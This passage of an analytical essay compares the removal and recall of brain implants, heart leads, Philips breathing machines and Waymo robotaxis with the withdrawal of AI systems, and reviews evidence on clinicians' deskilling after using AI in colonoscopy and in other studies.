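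### Rita Leggett and NeuroVista

*Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (Kenneally, 2021) describes the case of Rita Leggett. Her implant comes closer to embedded AI than any of these stimulators because its usefulness depended on an algorithm that had learned from her brain.

Leggett, an Australian, was born with epilepsy. From the age of 18 she had a seizure every week or so, and no drug she tried worked. She couldn't drive or swim. She once fell down stairs and broke her jaw so badly that surgeons had to rebuild it with a piece of her rib. In November 2010, aged 49, she became one of 15 people to receive NeuroVista's device in its first human trial.

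Wires ran under her skin from the strip on her brain to a unit in her chest, which sent the signals to a handheld box. A cluster of computers in a laboratory searched the recordings for patterns. After perhaps half a dozen of her typical seizures, the researchers had enough data to tune the algorithm to her. From then on, a red light on the box warned her about 15 minutes before a seizure. The first time it came on she was at the hairdresser's, and she had time to get home to bed. Later she took medication whenever she saw the light, and the seizures stopped.

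She was one of only three patients, out of the ten who completed the trial, who did remarkably well with the device. She said of it, "We became one." She tried online dating and got married. At the wedding she put the handheld box aside because it didn't go with her dress, and she felt she would be fine.

In 2013 her neurologist told her that NeuroVista had run out of money and the implant would have to come out. The company had spent $70 million and couldn't find more investors. It would no longer be there to help if the battery died, a wire broke or the wound became infected. Her husband offered to buy the device, but the company refused because the device contained proprietary components, New Atlas reports. He also looked into a second mortgage. Her doctors let her keep the implant for as long as they could, and she eventually agreed to the operation.

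Nobody offered Leggett counselling. When Kenneally visited her in January 2020, more than six years later, she began to cry as soon as they discussed the device. "I miss my device," she said. But by then she was free of seizures. Previously, each seizure had left her too confused to notice the warning signs of the next. Now she recognizes a "flip-floppy" feeling, sometimes asks her husband if he thinks it is real, and usually takes a pill. She told Kenneally that losing the device was terrible, that she had gained something valuable from it, and that she would love to have another.

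According to Neurotech Reports, several people in Northstar Neuroscience's depression trial also had to have their stimulators removed, despite good results, when the company closed in 2009 after a failed stroke trial.

### Did the removal take part of her?

Frederic Gilbert, a philosopher at the University of Tasmania, first telephoned Leggett in 2015 and came to believe that the surgeons had removed more than a device. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) base *How I became myself after merging with a computer* on interviews with one participant over six years. After implantation she felt more capable and more continuous as a person. After the removal she suffered lasting harm, which they link to the loss of that continuity. They conclude that removal "robbed" her of abilities she had gained with the device, and that this may have infringed her rights.

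Vooijs and colleagues summarize a version of the argument in which the patient becomes a new person after implantation, in "symbiosis" with the machine. On this view, the consent she gave before implantation can't cover removal from the person she has become, so doctors have to ask again.

Some philosophers support this with the extended mind thesis, the view that objects outside the brain can form part of someone's mind. If that is right, implants are among the best candidates for being part of the mind, and a legal right to mental integrity could protect them, as *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* argues. Other theories confine the mind to what happens inside the head. *Non-voluntary BCI explantation* (Cassinadri and Ienca, 2024) examines Leggett's case under both kinds of theory to work out what researchers owed her.

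It would be better if her claim didn't depend on settling that dispute. The device warned her, but she decided what to do and took the pill. Someone who can set the box aside on her wedding day doesn't seem to be leaving part of her mind behind. But a blind person whose guide dog dies has also suffered an enormous loss, and we can recognize that without a theory of the mind.

The evidence for the stronger claim is also thinner than the number of papers suggests, because much of this literature relies on one woman's testimony. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the 15 trial patients. "Patient 6" said of the device that "it became me" and "with this device I found myself". Kenneally quotes Leggett saying almost the same words to Gilbert when he interviewed her, and she was the sixth and last patient he reached. Patient 6 is plainly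 Leggett, and so is "Patient R", whom later ethicists discuss.

The other five reported nothing like a merger. Three felt more confident with the device, and one of these said it hadn't changed him as a person. A fourth mostly ignored its warnings, and the fifth found the device very distressing. Gilbert and colleagues say that the results don't generalize, and that interviews can't establish whether patients describe themselves accurately. Gilbert also first spoke to Leggett two years after the operation, when grief may have affected her memories of the device. These limits mean that nobody knows how common her experience is, but they don't make her account untrue. Her neurologist, Terry O'Brien, co-wrote the 2017 paper, so the account isn't just a sympathetic outsider's impression.

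Her doctors' safety argument is harder to dismiss. Argus II users have kept unsupported implants at their own risk, but the case for giving Leggett the same choice is weaker, because an infection next to the brain is much worse than a dead implant in an eye that was already blind. The doctors might also have been able to switch the device off safely and leave it in place, as happens after most trials. That would have spared her an operation but not given back what she missed. According to Vooijs and colleagues, she described switching it off as "the beginning of a mourning period".

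She had also volunteered for an experiment, which would eventually end. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, accept that a patient can validly agree in advance to have a device removed. But they deny that this settles the matter years later, since nobody can know beforehand what it will be like to live with the implant and depend on it. They concede that illness and childbirth also change people in unforeseeable ways, but think implants differ when patients come to depend on the device and also experience it as part of how they act. They want researchers to ask for consent again at intervals, and to treat leaving a study and agreeing to removal as separate decisions.

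Separating those decisions seems sensible and would take little effort. It would protect patients from surgery done only because a protocol requires it. It would have helped Leggett less, since she was asked and eventually agreed because the alternative by then was an implant that nobody would maintain.

Gilbert's view is harder to apply to patients whose device may be harming them. A woman in the BROADEN depression trial wrote to him in 2013. After her surgery she had felt detached from herself and become suicidal. Her doctors wanted to remove the implant, but she refused because she thought it might still help, and they told her she wasn't competent to decide. Gilbert found her long emails coherent and thought removal would arguably violate her rights. But an implant that can change who someone is can also change whether they want to keep it. It is hard to give the new self full authority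 over the device without knowing whether the device is making the patient ill.

### Patients who were better off without it

Hannah Galvin received the same NeuroVista device at 22 and hated it almost at once. She had coped with epilepsy by treating her seizures as brief interruptions. Now the device's light flashed all day because she was having as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She became depressed, and was enormously relieved when surgeons took the device out, Kenneally reports.

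Some patients no longer need their device. Vooijs and colleagues found five studies in which doctors removed spinal cord stimulators because the pain had gone completely, and one in which a patient with Tourette syndrome no longer had tics. It would be odd to describe removal as a loss for these patients.

No one knows how many patients resemble Galvin and how many resemble Leggett. None of the 100 publications systematically assessed patients' psychological state before and after removal. People who recover without trouble have little reason to contact a philosopher like Gilbert, but some of those he doesn't hear from may have had bad outcomes. He has noticed that he sometimes stops hearing from patients who did poorly, and he knows of several who killed themselves after receiving an implant.

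### What removal achieved

Galvin's implant was reversible in most of the ways one might expect. After its removal, the warnings stopped and she could go back to living without it. But removal couldn't fully restore her earlier state, because she still knew about the hundred seizures a day.

The woman with the infected stimulator had it removed, and the lesion, if it worked, would substitute for it. In exchange, she gave up any prospect of restoration. An Argus II user whose implant is fully removed can return to life without artificial vision, though with an eye that lacks its lens. For the Parkinson's patients who went into crisis, even stopping stimulation was an emergency, and a surgeon could not return them to how they had lived before.

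Leggett's system stopped and surgeons removed it, both against her wishes. No company provided a substitute, but she partly replaced the device herself by learning to recognize the signs its algorithm had been detecting for her. She didn't go back to having weekly seizures, and she was probably better off than if she had never had the device. But she lost the life she could have had if it had stayed, and a maker could keep all five promises without giving her that.

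## Recalls: when a faulty device is safer left in place

Rita Leggett's doctors removed a working implant because nobody would maintain it. Yet doctors often leave a faulty implant in the patient, even after the maker has recalled it. Under US device law, a recall often doesn't mean taking the product back.

### What a recall involves

A recall is a maker's or regulator's action to correct or take back a product already in use. A correction deals with the problem wherever the device is, and a removal takes the device away from where people use or sell it. FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* lists actions that may count as a recall, including adjusting a device's settings, relabeling it, monitoring patients' health and simply telling patients about the problem.

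The device must also break a law that the FDA enforces, seriously enough that the agency would otherwise take legal action, such as seizing the product (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*). A company that discontinues a lawful product, as Second Sight did with the Argus II, hasn't recalled it. Companies start nearly all recalls themselves. The FDA can order one but has rarely needed to.

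The FDA's most serious recall category, Class I, is for products with a reasonable chance of causing serious health problems or death. There were 338 Class I device recalls from 2019 through 2023, according to an FDA spokesperson quoted by Medical Xpress (2024). Of these, 174 were removals and 164 were corrections, so in almost half the makers tried to fix the problem without removing the devices. The makers of MitraClip, an implant for leaking heart valves, went through three rounds of recalls without taking any devices out of use.

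Even a "removal" may leave the device in people's bodies, because the maker can comply by collecting only the unused stock. The FDA explains that when an implant might fail unexpectedly, companies often ask doctors to discuss with each patient whether taking it out is riskier than leaving it in.

### Should a working heart lead come out?

Numbers make that discussion easier to follow, and some of the best come from heart leads. An implanted defibrillator is a battery-powered generator, usually under the skin of the chest, that shocks the heart when its rhythm becomes deadly. The lead is the wire that connects it to the heart. If the lead breaks, the shock may not arrive when needed. The defibrillator may also mistake electrical noise from the break for a dangerous rhythm and give a conscious patient repeated painful shocks.

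Doctors had implanted about 268,000 of Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads when the company recalled them in October 2007. By then it had confirmed 665 fractures in returned leads and identified five deaths to which a fracture may have contributed, according to Medtronic's *Urgent Medical Device Information*. Medtronic told doctors to stop implanting the leads and to take unused ones out of circulation, NEJM Clinician reported. But a panel of doctors advising the company thought it inappropriate to remove implanted leads as a precaution, except in unusual cases. By March 2009 the panel had linked 13 deaths to the leads, including four that followed attempts to extract a lead, according to Medtronic's *Sprint Fidelis® Model 6949 Lead Performance* (2009).

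Medtronic had an obvious interest in advice that kept its leads in place. However, Bracke and van Gelder (2015), who had no funding for their work, reach much the same conclusion from the published literature in *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads*. They also point to the earlier case of a pacemaker lead called the Accufix, which its maker recalled in 1994 after two deaths and two injuries (Kay, 1999, *Risks of spontaneous injury and extraction of an active fixation pacemakerlead*). Doctors then rushed to extract the leads, and the extractions caused more fatal complications than the broken wires had.

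Three of the figures that Bracke and van Gelder collect are enough for a rough calculation:

- About 3% of Fidelis leads fail each year. (The measured rates vary: 9.1% failed within five years among 21,500 patients in Medtronic's own monitoring data, and 16.8% in a Canadian group of 3,126.)
- Of the patients who receive defibrillators, 2–3% would die each year without a working one.
- One patient died in a series of 308 Fidelis extractions, which is a risk of about 0.32%.

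If every broken lead went unnoticed for a full year, keeping the lead would carry a yearly risk of death of about 3% × 3%, or 0.09%, which fits Bracke and van Gelder's estimate of less than 0.1%. After three and a half years, the total risk would equal that of one extraction, so extraction would be safer for anyone expecting to live longer than that.

But most breaks are found sooner, through routine checks or because the patient gets a shock. Medtronic also expected its software alert to warn 76% of patients with a break three days before any unneeded shock. If we assume that breaks last three months on average before somebody deals with them, the yearly risk falls to about 0.02% and the break-even point rises to 14 years.

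The new lead might fail too. *Why and When ICD Leads Are Extracted* cites yearly failure rates for defibrillator leads of 0.27%, 0.54% and 2.6%. At 0.54%, the benefits of extraction take almost 18 years to outweigh its risks. Around 5% of these patients die each year anyway, so only about two in five would live that long.

By the same calculation, extraction becomes the better choice for someone certain to live another ten years once the failure rate reaches about 5% a year. Bracke and van Gelder cite one team whose Fidelis leads did fail at about that rate, 5.2% a year.

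These estimates are imprecise, since one death in 308 operations is compatible with a true risk anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.8%. The calculation also includes only deaths. In another series of Fidelis patients, 8.1% had major complications from extraction, which is a further reason not to operate. The unneeded shocks are a reason to operate, and some patients may dread them enough to accept a higher risk of dying in surgery.

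The case for leaving the lead in place is stronger with St. Jude Medical's Riata, another recalled defibrillator lead. Researchers who followed 4,358 Riata leads for a median of five years attributed one death to lead failure, whereas one patient died in a series of 121 Riata extractions. Even if the researchers had missed nine deaths out of ten, it would take about 18 years for the risk of dying from lead failure to match the risk of dying from extraction.

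Surgeons can disconnect a suspect lead, leave it in place and run a new one beside it. Bracke and van Gelder found no support for extracting leads that no longer work but aren't infected. In one study of 531 patients with abandoned pacemaker leads, only 18 later needed an extraction.

Adding a lead has its own risks, though. In one large study, 12.7% of patients had major complications when surgeons added a lead, compared with 4.9% when they replaced only the generator. For the Fidelis, Bracke and van Gelder therefore prefer to add the new lead when the generator is due for replacement, since the patient needs an operation then anyway.

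Waiting indefinitely isn't safe either. *Extraction outcomes of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator leads vary by manufacturer and model family*, the largest study of its kind, found that major complications from extraction were more likely once a lead had been in the body for over 15 years. Scar tissue is part of the reason.

Doctors could defend leaving hundreds of thousands of faulty leads in place only because they knew roughly how often the leads failed and had ways to catch a failure early.

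### The Philips breathing machines

People with sleep apnea repeatedly stop breathing while they sleep. Many use a bedside machine that keeps their airway open by blowing air through a mask. In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of these machines, along with some ventilators, because the sound-damping foam inside could break down and release particles and chemicals into the air patients breathed.

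Patients could stop using the recalled Philips sleep apnea machines without surgery, but their sleep apnea would then go untreated. Philips at first advised them to stop using the machines and then consult a doctor. In November 2021 it began advising them to consult a doctor first, according to Philips (2021). From the start, it had told people on life-sustaining ventilators to keep using them.

The FDA acknowledged in its *FAQs on Philips Respironics Ventilator, BiPAP Machine, and CPAP Machine Recalls* that, for some patients, stopping could be riskier than continuing to use a recalled machine. In its *Philips Recall Notice*, the hospital group NewYork-Presbyterian suggested that patients with severe apnea might choose to continue, while those with mild or moderate apnea might choose to pause until a replacement came, perhaps sleeping on their side in the meantime.

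This advice was sensible but much vaguer than the advice on heart leads, because patients had to weigh a known illness against a risk from the chemicals that nobody had measured. In December 2022, a year and a half after the recall began, Philips still hadn't given the FDA all the information the agency wanted about that risk.

They also had to do so for a long time. Until mid-April 2023, Philips's website listed 2,460,000 "new replacement devices and repair kits". The FDA objected that this figure included kits the company had shipped to its own repair facilities, and that it had sent considerably fewer replaced or repaired machines to American consumers. Some people were therefore still waiting 22 months after the recall.

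Repaired machines weren't always safe either. That same month the FDA issued a recall summary for some machines Philips had already reworked. Philips had given them wrong or duplicate serial numbers, so they might run on the wrong prescription or deliver no therapy.

The main difficulty with the heart lead was removing it. Patients could easily stop using the breathing machine, but they still needed help breathing at night, and replacements were hard to get because one company had to repair or replace millions of machines at once.

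### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Software should be easier to fix than hardware, since a maker can send everyone the same correction without making or shipping anything. The FDA has now cleared enough AI medical devices for researchers to study their recalls. Most analyze medical images. Nearly all reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a maker to show that its device is similar to one already on sale, but not to test it prospectively on people.

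Recalls of these devices are uncommon but tend to come early. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them (6.3%). Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted 43 recalled devices out of 903, with a median of 458 days from approval to recall.

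Recalls of AI-enabled devices appear to have different causes from ordinary device recalls. Chen and colleagues examined 162 of them and found that makers blamed software design for 42%, compared with 7% of recalls across all 510(k) devices. For another 23%, the makers were still investigating. Lee and colleagues sorted 182 recalls by what went wrong for the user, and 109 involved mistaken diagnoses or measurements. In Ren and colleagues' data, the problems reported most often for recalled devices concerned how people used them, and a hospital can have such problems even when a program works as its designers intended.

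Clinical testing seems to make recalls less likely. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. Ren and colleagues' study found a similar pattern, with raw recall rates of 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one, though it included only 43 recalls.

Early recalls are fairly good news for a hospital that treats adoption as a trial, since stopping is probably easiest in the first year. But a recall date shows only when the maker acted. Hospitals can't use it to detect slower harms, such as radiologists losing the habit of examining scans themselves.

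These studies also don't show that software is quick to fix. When Lee and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2024, 108 of the 182 recalls remained unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. Some of those devices may have been working properly by then, because the FDA closes a recall only once it is satisfied that the danger has gone. Recall figures can also understate software problems. Standalone programs had a recall rate of only 2.1% in Ren and colleagues' data, against 12.1% for software combined with hardware, but makers can correct a program with an update that they never label a recall, and Lee and colleagues had no way to count those updates.

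### Waymo's robotaxis

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had both the means and the authority to correct its whole fleet. According to its filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), seven of its cars drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction near San Francisco on 18 May 2026. The company restricted freeway driving the next day. It began sending out new software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated all 3,871 vehicles by 29 June, six weeks after the incident, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

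Unlike Philips, Waymo owned every affected vehicle, so it didn't have to find customers, write to them or persuade them to send anything back. The withdrawal was also partial, since the cars kept working on city streets. People who needed the freeway could still go with a human driver.

But the correction didn't stop incidents involving closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In one incident, three cars entered a construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

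On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. ABC News reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) that Waymo suspended freeway rides the same day in all five areas that had them, including those in Arizona, Florida and Texas, where California has no authority. California wants evidence that the corrections work before it lifts the ban. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state hasn't said how long its review will take.

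Waymo then filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police directing traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had finished correcting on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The second concerned closed freeway lanes, and at the end of November Waymo's only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways.

An update can be installed on every affected car and still not fix the fault. When Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 over cars that drove past stopped school buses, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) recorded that all the affected vehicles already had the new software. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether that update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway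 Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A regulator can check that 3,000 cars have received an update much faster than it can find out whether the update works.

Waymo could still tolerate a failed fix, because taking its cars off the freeway did little harm. When the first freeway correction failed, it withdrew the cars again, and passengers had a slower trip. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If that holds on freeways, the withdrawal also put some passengers in more danger, because they switched to a human driver. But the figure covers driverless miles in general, and human drivers seldom drive into construction zones by mistake, so the comparison on freeways could be less favorable to Waymo.

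### How well the implant analogy fits AI

Embedded AI can resemble any of these cases, depending mainly on who holds the system. A company runs a hosted model on its own servers, and people use it over the internet. Anyone can copy a downloadable model and run it on their own computer. The table compares both with a brain implant, a heart lead and a robotaxi fleet.

| | Who can stop it | Is there a substitute? | What stopping does to users | What stays behind |
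|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain implant | A doctor, or often the patient | Sometimes drugs or another device, often nothing as good | Symptoms may return, occasionally worse than before | Often the device itself, and any damage from surgery |
| Heart lead | A doctor, for one patient at a time | A new lead, at the price of an operation | They have no protection until the new lead works | Often the old lead, disconnected |
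| Robotaxi fleet | The company, or a state within its borders | Human drivers | A slower or dearer trip | Very little in passengers' lives |
| Hosted model | The company, or a government that can compel it | Usually another model, which may behave differently | Everyone loses it at once, and the harm depends on their reliance | Past output and decisions, and the company's own copy |
| Downloadable model | Each holder, for their own copy only | Usually another model | Nothing, for anyone who keeps a copy | Every copy that nobody deletes, and past output |

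A hosted model is most like the robotaxi fleet in the first column, since one company can stop it everywhere in a day. But people who rely on it may be more like the Philips patients if they have no other way to do the work. The downloadable model has no good medical parallel. Doctors can, at least in principle, trace the patients who still have a recalled heart lead in their bodies, and the lead can't be copied. A developer that withdraws a downloadable model can stop offering new copies, much as Medtronic stopped supplying new leads, but it may not know who already has a copy, and those people can make more.

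The surgical evidence is the weakest guide to AI. The main number in the heart-lead calculation is the risk of extraction, which has no counterpart in most software. Removing an AI system does harm through whatever goes wrong while people do without it, and that is much harder to estimate. The Fidelis case therefore doesn't show that a faulty AI system is generally safer left running, because the danger of extracting a lead comes from scar tissue and blood vessels.

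People probably also suffer less when a typical AI system stops than patients in the medical cases did when their devices stopped. Those patients were seriously ill before they got the device, and they still had the illness when the device stopped. An office that loses its drafting software just drafts more slowly. The comparison is fairer for AI that does something people urgently need, such as reading emergency scans in a hospital that no longer has enough radiologists.

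In another respect, faulty heart leads are an easier problem than a faulty AI model. The leads broke one at a time, at a few percent a year, so doctors could track the failures and replace broken leads as they found them. A flaw in an AI model is in every copy from the first day, and the same unusual input can trigger it in all of them. Doctors could also decide patient by patient, keeping the lead in a frail 85-year-old and replacing it in a healthy 50-year-old. A company that shuts down a hosted model usually makes one decision for all its users, including those who would be better off keeping the faulty version.

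The Philips recall is probably the most useful medical case for AI because patients could stop using the machine at any time, without surgery. Stopping was still hard because they needed the treatment, nobody could tell them how dangerous the machine was, and everyone else who had one was waiting for a replacement too. Users of a hosted model wouldn't have to wait for a replacement to be manufactured, since a rival with enough computing capacity can give them access the same day. But they would still have to test whether the rival's model handles their work equally well, and they would all be doing so at the same time.

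## What people lose when an AI system is withdrawn: skill and attachment

Patients whose breathing machines were recalled had never been able to treat their own sleep apnea, so they did not lose a skill by relying on the machines. But a doctor who has spent decades looking for disease unaided might lose some of that ability after working with an AI system. Withdrawing the system would then leave the doctor worse at finding disease than before it was introduced. Other users grow attached to a particular chatbot, and losing it is more like losing a companion.

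### Losing a skill, never learning it and not trying

Deskilling happens when people lose a skill because a machine has been doing the work. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes it from "never-skilling", in which the machine does the work that would have taught a beginner. People may also keep the skill but make less effort because the machine usually does the task.

All of these people may do equally badly on the day the AI is withdrawn, but some of their problems are harder to fix than others. A radiologist who has stopped concentrating can start again the same day. One whose skill has faded needs practice, which *AI as Teammate* (2026) describes as fairly straightforward to provide in principle, since the hospital only has to bring back the practice that the AI displaced. A trainee who never learned the skill needs to be taught from the beginning by experienced colleagues,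 whom the hospital may no longer employ.

Comparing people before and after they use AI can miss the trainee's loss entirely. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) therefore measures both deskilling and restoration against how well people would have decided had they never used the algorithm. This comparison requires a control group that never had the AI, which few workplaces have.

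### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

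Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software was then on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without AI in the three months after. It leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, when the doctors were still getting used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average.

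Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

*Brainrot* (2026), a position paper that calls deskilling an overlooked risk of AI, cites this study's random assignment and concludes that the AI substantially reduced the doctors' ability. But the random assignment only determined which examinations used AI after installation, so it can't rule out other changes between the two periods as the cause.

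One such change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres could then take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), thought the extra work might explain the result. It might, but the doctors' total workload probably rose by less than those numbers suggest, because they had stopped doing screening examinations. The patients from the waiting lists may also have been less likely to have adenomas. In more than a third of cases, the researchers didn't know why the patient was being examined.

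The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the original 28.4%, though that gap could be chance. If the software helps, the doctors should have beaten their old rate when using it. Perhaps they had become less careful even with the AI on, or perhaps these patients had fewer adenomas to find. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per examination without AI hardly changed.

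Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognize an adenoma in three months, while still doing nearly half their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the software made the doctors less motivated and focused. If that is right, much of the "deskilling" was a lapse of attention, which should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

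### What happened when doctors lost the AI

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested withdrawal more directly in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors in Norway did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) at least 5 mm across.

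| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The less experienced doctors still seemed to do a little better than before, but this improvement disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and other factors.

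Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) But the Norwegian study can't show whether the doctors' skill fell and recovered or never fell at all, because it didn't test them without AI during the middle phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it much. Their result is also compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

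*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a Japanese hospital for three years while half the examination rooms had AI. The study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The doctors' detection rate without AI did not decline, and those who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand got better. However, the doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide some deskilling.

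A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers without the AI as with it. It suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths, in which case withdrawing it could help patients. But the study wasn't randomized, so the AI rooms may have had fewer patients with cancer, even though the researchers tried to match the two groups.

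There is less evidence on never-skilling in colonoscopy. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied only six doctors and found that those who learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who learned conventionally.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. On the evidence so far, hospitals could probably withdraw colonoscopy AI without lasting damage to experienced doctors' skills. There is much less evidence about doctors who have used such a tool for every examination over ten years.

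### Experiments outside medicine

Psychologists can randomly assign people to use AI, which solves the main problem with the Polish study, but they usually test easier skills over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants a chatbot to help with fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, people who had lost the AI solved 57% of those problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had it. The people who lost it also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%.

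Part of that gap may have come from how the researchers excluded weak participants. Someone who couldn't do fractions could stay in the AI group by copying the chatbot's answers, while someone equally weak in the other group was more likely to be dropped. In the second experiment, which analyzed 585 people, the researchers fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

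Most of the loss was among people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so asking for answers may not have caused the difference. They also earned the same whether they solved a problem or skipped it, whereas a nurse calculating a dose has much more reason to persist when the software fails.

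Sessions lasted around 15 minutes, and people started the final problems right after losing access to the AI. The experiments therefore show that people do worse in the first few minutes without AI, but not whether they do worse the next day. People may also have done worse because they had practised less, rather than because they had lost a skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found something similar with logic puzzles. People who never asked for AI help improved substantially, and later solved 3.86 items a minute, compared with 3.42 for those who had asked. Here too people chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles hard probably asked more often.

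Other experiments have had mixed results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial in high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI help during practice lowered students' scores when they later worked without it, while a tutoring version largely avoided the harm. The paper also cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they used it, and they showed no loss of skill afterwards.

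The fullest measurements of recovery come from a study that did not involve AI. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* (Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues, 2026) reports on 25 medical students who were retested a year after an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification and had hardly practised since. Their median time for the task had risen from 28.5 to 34.1 minutes, and their errors from 42 to 56. When they tried again after a break of about five minutes, they were as fast as they had been after the course. Their quality scores also improved but did not fully recover.

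So even beginners kept much of what they had learned and regained some of the rest within an hour. Some of the apparent loss was probably because they hadn't warmed up, as they had before the earlier tests. Experienced surgeons might keep more, but they also do much harder tasks.

Pilots have long worked with automation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes research finding that their manual skills stay largely intact, but they get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. These are the abilities a pilot needs most if the autopilot stops unexpectedly. A hospital that wants to know whether its staff could manage without AI should therefore test how they handle unusual cases as well as routine ones.

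### A model in which skill hardly comes back

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a much more pessimistic claim: once people have delegated a skill for long enough, they may be practically unable to recover it. Their mathematical model tracks human capability, H, and the share of tasks people delegate to AI, D. Both run from 0 to 1. Capability changes over time according to this equation:

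dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term describes learning, at a speed set by α. People learn only from tasks they do themselves, so learning slows as D rises. It also slows as they approach mastery, and it is very slow when they have almost no skill. The small number ε, usually 0.01, lets them learn a little even when they start with no skill. The last term describes forgetting, which happens at a speed set by β and increases with delegation.

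A second equation describes delegation:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

Here K is the AI's capability compared with a human expert's. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate too (D̄ is average delegation). The parameters γ and δ set the strength of these two influences. People who delegate get less practice and become less skilled, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so they delegate more.

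In Park and colleagues' model, as long as the AI's capability, K, is below 1, a population can settle into either keeping all its skill and delegating nothing, or delegating everything and having no skill left. The "paradox" is that a better AI can leave people much less capable. In a simulation of 100 people over 200 time steps, people's average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and to 0.16 at K = 0.90. Park and colleagues call the point where average capability drops most steeply K*, and put it at about 0.85.

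Park and colleagues calculate from test scores in medicine, law, coding and general knowledge that GPT-4 had already reached a K of 0.86 in March 2023. If the threshold, K*, is real, people have been using AI above it for more than three years. But K* comes from the simulation, where random fluctuations push people into dependence. In the equations alone, the skilled state remains stable until K reaches 1. Park and colleagues describe K* as a hypothesis.

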